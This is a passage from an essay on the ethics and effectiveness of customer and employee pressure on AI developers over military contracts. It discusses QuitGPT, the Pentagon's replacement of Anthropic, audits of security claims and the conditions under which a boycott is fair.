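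Customers bear much less responsibility than companies. Holly Lawford-Smith, a philosopher, applies Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity to shoppers and finds them complicit in global labour injustice in at least two of the ways described in that account. But those shoppers are paying for goods that exploited workers made, whereas most ChatGPT subscribers are paying for help with their own work, and the Pentagon pays separately for what it uses. Subscriptions help fund the models that the Pentagon buys, but that is only a slight connection. So subscribers have a fairly weak reason to leave just to avoid complicity, but a better reason to leave together with many others to change what OpenAI does.

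### Pressing the likely substitutes

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly, which shows that one company's refusal is unlikely to stop a use that a rich buyer wants and the law allows. It is much weaker evidence against pressing the whole industry. Rivals signed quickly partly because they expected to lose little by it. If pressure from customers and staff had led each of them to expect larger losses, the Pentagon would have been less likely to find a replacement, and Anthropic's refusal would have achieved more.

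Campaigners should therefore focus mainly on the companies likely to take over a contract, and press them before they sign. The Google employees' letter of April 2026 targeted the right company but arrived on the day of the deal. If campaigners press only the most careful developer, such as by demanding that it give up all military work, its contracts may just go to a company with weaker limits.

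The objection is stronger against a demand that one developer stop building more capable models. A developer that refuses a contract withholds one product from one buyer, but a developer that stops alone may lose its influence over the rest of the industry while the danger from its rivals keeps growing. People who want a pause therefore have more reason to ask for commitments that apply to several developers at once.

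### Publicity and the pull away from law

Customers can only reward standards they know about. There is little sign that the people who moved to Claude after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon knew or minded that the company had just dropped its promise to pause. Friedman called social responsibility "window-dressing" when it mainly served to win goodwill, and he admired owners who rejected the tactic as close to fraud. Lechterman and colleagues worry that when companies join political campaigns, citizens often can't tell whether a company means what it says or is disguising a business strategy.

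A company's motive matters less if people can check its conduct. A developer that keeps its ban on surveillance because the ban helps sell subscriptions is still keeping it. Problems arise when a company can get credit for standards it doesn't keep, or when credit for one decision protects it from criticism of another. People can reduce this problem by praising specific acts instead of companies. For example, it was consistent to admire Anthropic's refusal and complain about its new safety policy in the same week.

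Customers may also care less about ethics than they say. *The Myth of the Ethical Consumer*, a 2010 study cited in an essay in the environmental magazine Atmos, found that most consumers overstate their loyalty to socially and ecologically sound products and that price influences them most. A developer that expects its customers to behave this way will take their threats to leave less seriously.

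Another objection is that pressure on companies distracts people from changing the law. A post on the LSE blog calls it seductive but dangerous to think of buying as a kind of voting. It quotes Friedman, who described the market as "a system of proportional representation" in which each man can vote for the colour of tie he wants. The comparison works for ties because one man's choice doesn't affect his neighbour's, but it fails for surveillance because subscribing to Claude doesn't remove a person's records from a government database.

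Friedman also answered people who think a problem is too urgent to leave to legislators. He said that they had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get by undemocratic means what they couldn't get democratically. This is a fair reply to a campaign that has lost the argument in public, but it fits the dispute over military AI less well, because polls found that more people supported the limits than opposed them, and Congress had barely debated the question.

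There is no good evidence on whether people who joined QuitGPT became more or less likely to write to Congress. The greater danger may come from the companies, which can offer a voluntary promise to make a law look unnecessary. Campaigners can guard against this by demanding the law as well. A company that says it would accept a ban on buying Americans' data should be willing to support one publicly, and customers can easily see whether it does.

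### Which standards suit pressure

Pressure works best when a company has made a clear promise, because its critics can hold it to its own standard. Friedman would have no objection, since he ruled out deception by businesses. The critics need to show only what the company promised and what it did. Microsoft, for example, acted against the Israeli unit only after reporters produced evidence that the unit was breaking one of the company's published rules.

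But if people punish only broken promises, companies will promise less. Campaigners can limit this effect by pressing companies that have made no promises to make specific ones, and by treating companies less harshly when they announce and explain that they are weakening a promise than when they hide it.

Campaigners find it harder to press for a disputed moral limit, because they can't settle the matter by quoting the company's own words. They have to persuade people that the limit is right, and their opponents can organise too, as Goya's supporters did. The outcome then depends on which side has more customers, or angrier ones, so it is weak evidence of who is right.

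Pressure can still be justified in such cases. Lechterman and colleagues regard the 1955–56 boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, as morally courageous, although many white residents wanted segregation. They note that the political process denied Black residents their rights, especially the right to vote. Americans who dislike autonomous weapons can vote, so they have less reason to bypass politics and should use pressure mainly to keep the question open until Congress decides it. Mass surveillance is closer to the Montgomery case because officials could use it against the voters who might remove them.

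Public pressure is least suited to technical safety practices, at least while companies keep those practices secret. Few customers object to good security for model weights, but they can't tell which companies have it, so they reward companies for claiming to have it.

Suppose that good security costs a company 40, and that customers who care about it bring 60 to any company they believe is secure. A company that pays for the security gains 20. A company that falsely claims to have it gains 60. If customers press harder and bring 120 instead, the honest company gains 80 and the dishonest one gains 120, so lying still earns 40 more.

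Suppose that an auditor exposes a false claim with probability p, and that an exposed company loses these customers. If the customers are worth 60, a lie brings in 60(1 − p) on average, and honesty pays better when p is above two-thirds. If they are worth 120, honesty pays better when p is above one-third. Public pressure, which was useless without disclosure, now makes honesty pay even when the audit is less likely to expose a lie. A regulator can also lower the threshold to one-third when customers are worth 60, by fining an exposed company 60. California's SB 53 takes this approach by penalising false statements about safety frameworks.

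A company can't publish every detail of its security, because that would help thieves. But it can let an independent auditor inspect its defences and publish the verdict, and customers can ask for that without understanding the technology. Most companies have disclosed little about how they protect model weights.

If customers leave companies that report dangerous test results, companies will test less, or test in ways that find nothing. It is better for customers to punish companies that refuse to test or publish than those that honestly report alarming results.

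### What fair pressure requires

Lechterman and colleagues borrow from the ethics of war to say when a boycott is justified. The boycott must have a morally important cause and a plausible way of succeeding. Harm to the target must be proportionate, and the organisers must minimise harm to bystanders. They should first rule out methods that rely more on discussion, and should publish reasonable demands with clear criteria for ending the boycott. The three philosophers disclose that they are contractors for a consultancy that has advised organisations on social media advertising, though nothing in their conditions obviously favours its clients. Valentin Beck (2018) also asks campaigners to be proportionate, as well as transparent.

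Their main example is #StopHateForProfit, in which more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on social media in July 2020 over hateful and false content, mostly on Facebook. The organisers asked for changes that Facebook could make fairly soon, including regular third-party audits and a senior civil rights post. But they limited the boycott to a month, and most of Facebook's advertising revenue came from small businesses, so Facebook lost very little money. The campaign drew extensive press coverage, which may have encouraged legislators to look harder at the company.

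Organisations that boycott should meet a higher standard than individuals. Lechterman and colleagues point out that corporations have far more money than citizens, that executives can take political positions without asking their staff or shareholders, and that a company may back a boycott to hurt a competitor. A business that drops OpenAI on principle should at least say whether it has an interest in a rival developer.

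QuitGPT was a proportionate campaign. People cancelled subscriptions, deleted an app and protested outside an office, all of which OpenAI could easily survive. Even if the organisers' estimate of cancellations was right, OpenAI would have lost too little revenue to threaten its employees' jobs. Trying to bankrupt the company over one contract would have been much harder to defend.

The campaign's claims were less careful, because its count of participants included people who had only shared a post. This probably didn't wrong OpenAI, which could check its own subscriber numbers, but some people may have joined because they thought the campaign was much larger than it was. The organisers could have published separate totals for cancellations, pledges and shares. They eventually did this in part when they gave Psst.org their estimate of cancellations.

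The campaign also stated its demands, but it combined two that had little to do with each other. OpenAI could meet the first, that it refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. It had less control over the second, that its executives stop giving money to Trump and the industry's super PACs. Brockman and his wife had given their own money to MAGA Inc., and Friedman regarded an executive who spends his own money on a cause as acting for himself, not the company. Customers are free to dislike a company for its president's politics, but tying the donations to the contract weakened the pressure on the contract, because OpenAI could not have ended the boycott just by giving the contract up.

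The organisers also wanted somebody to verify that OpenAI had met their demands, but the company had no realistic way to prove it because much of the work was classified and most of the contract was secret. They gave no credit for partial progress, such as the amendment of 2 March. They could instead have asked OpenAI to publish its full clauses on surveillance and weapons, remove the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and let an independent lawyer with a security clearance read the rest of the contract. In return, they could have promised to call off the boycott once the lawyer had reported.
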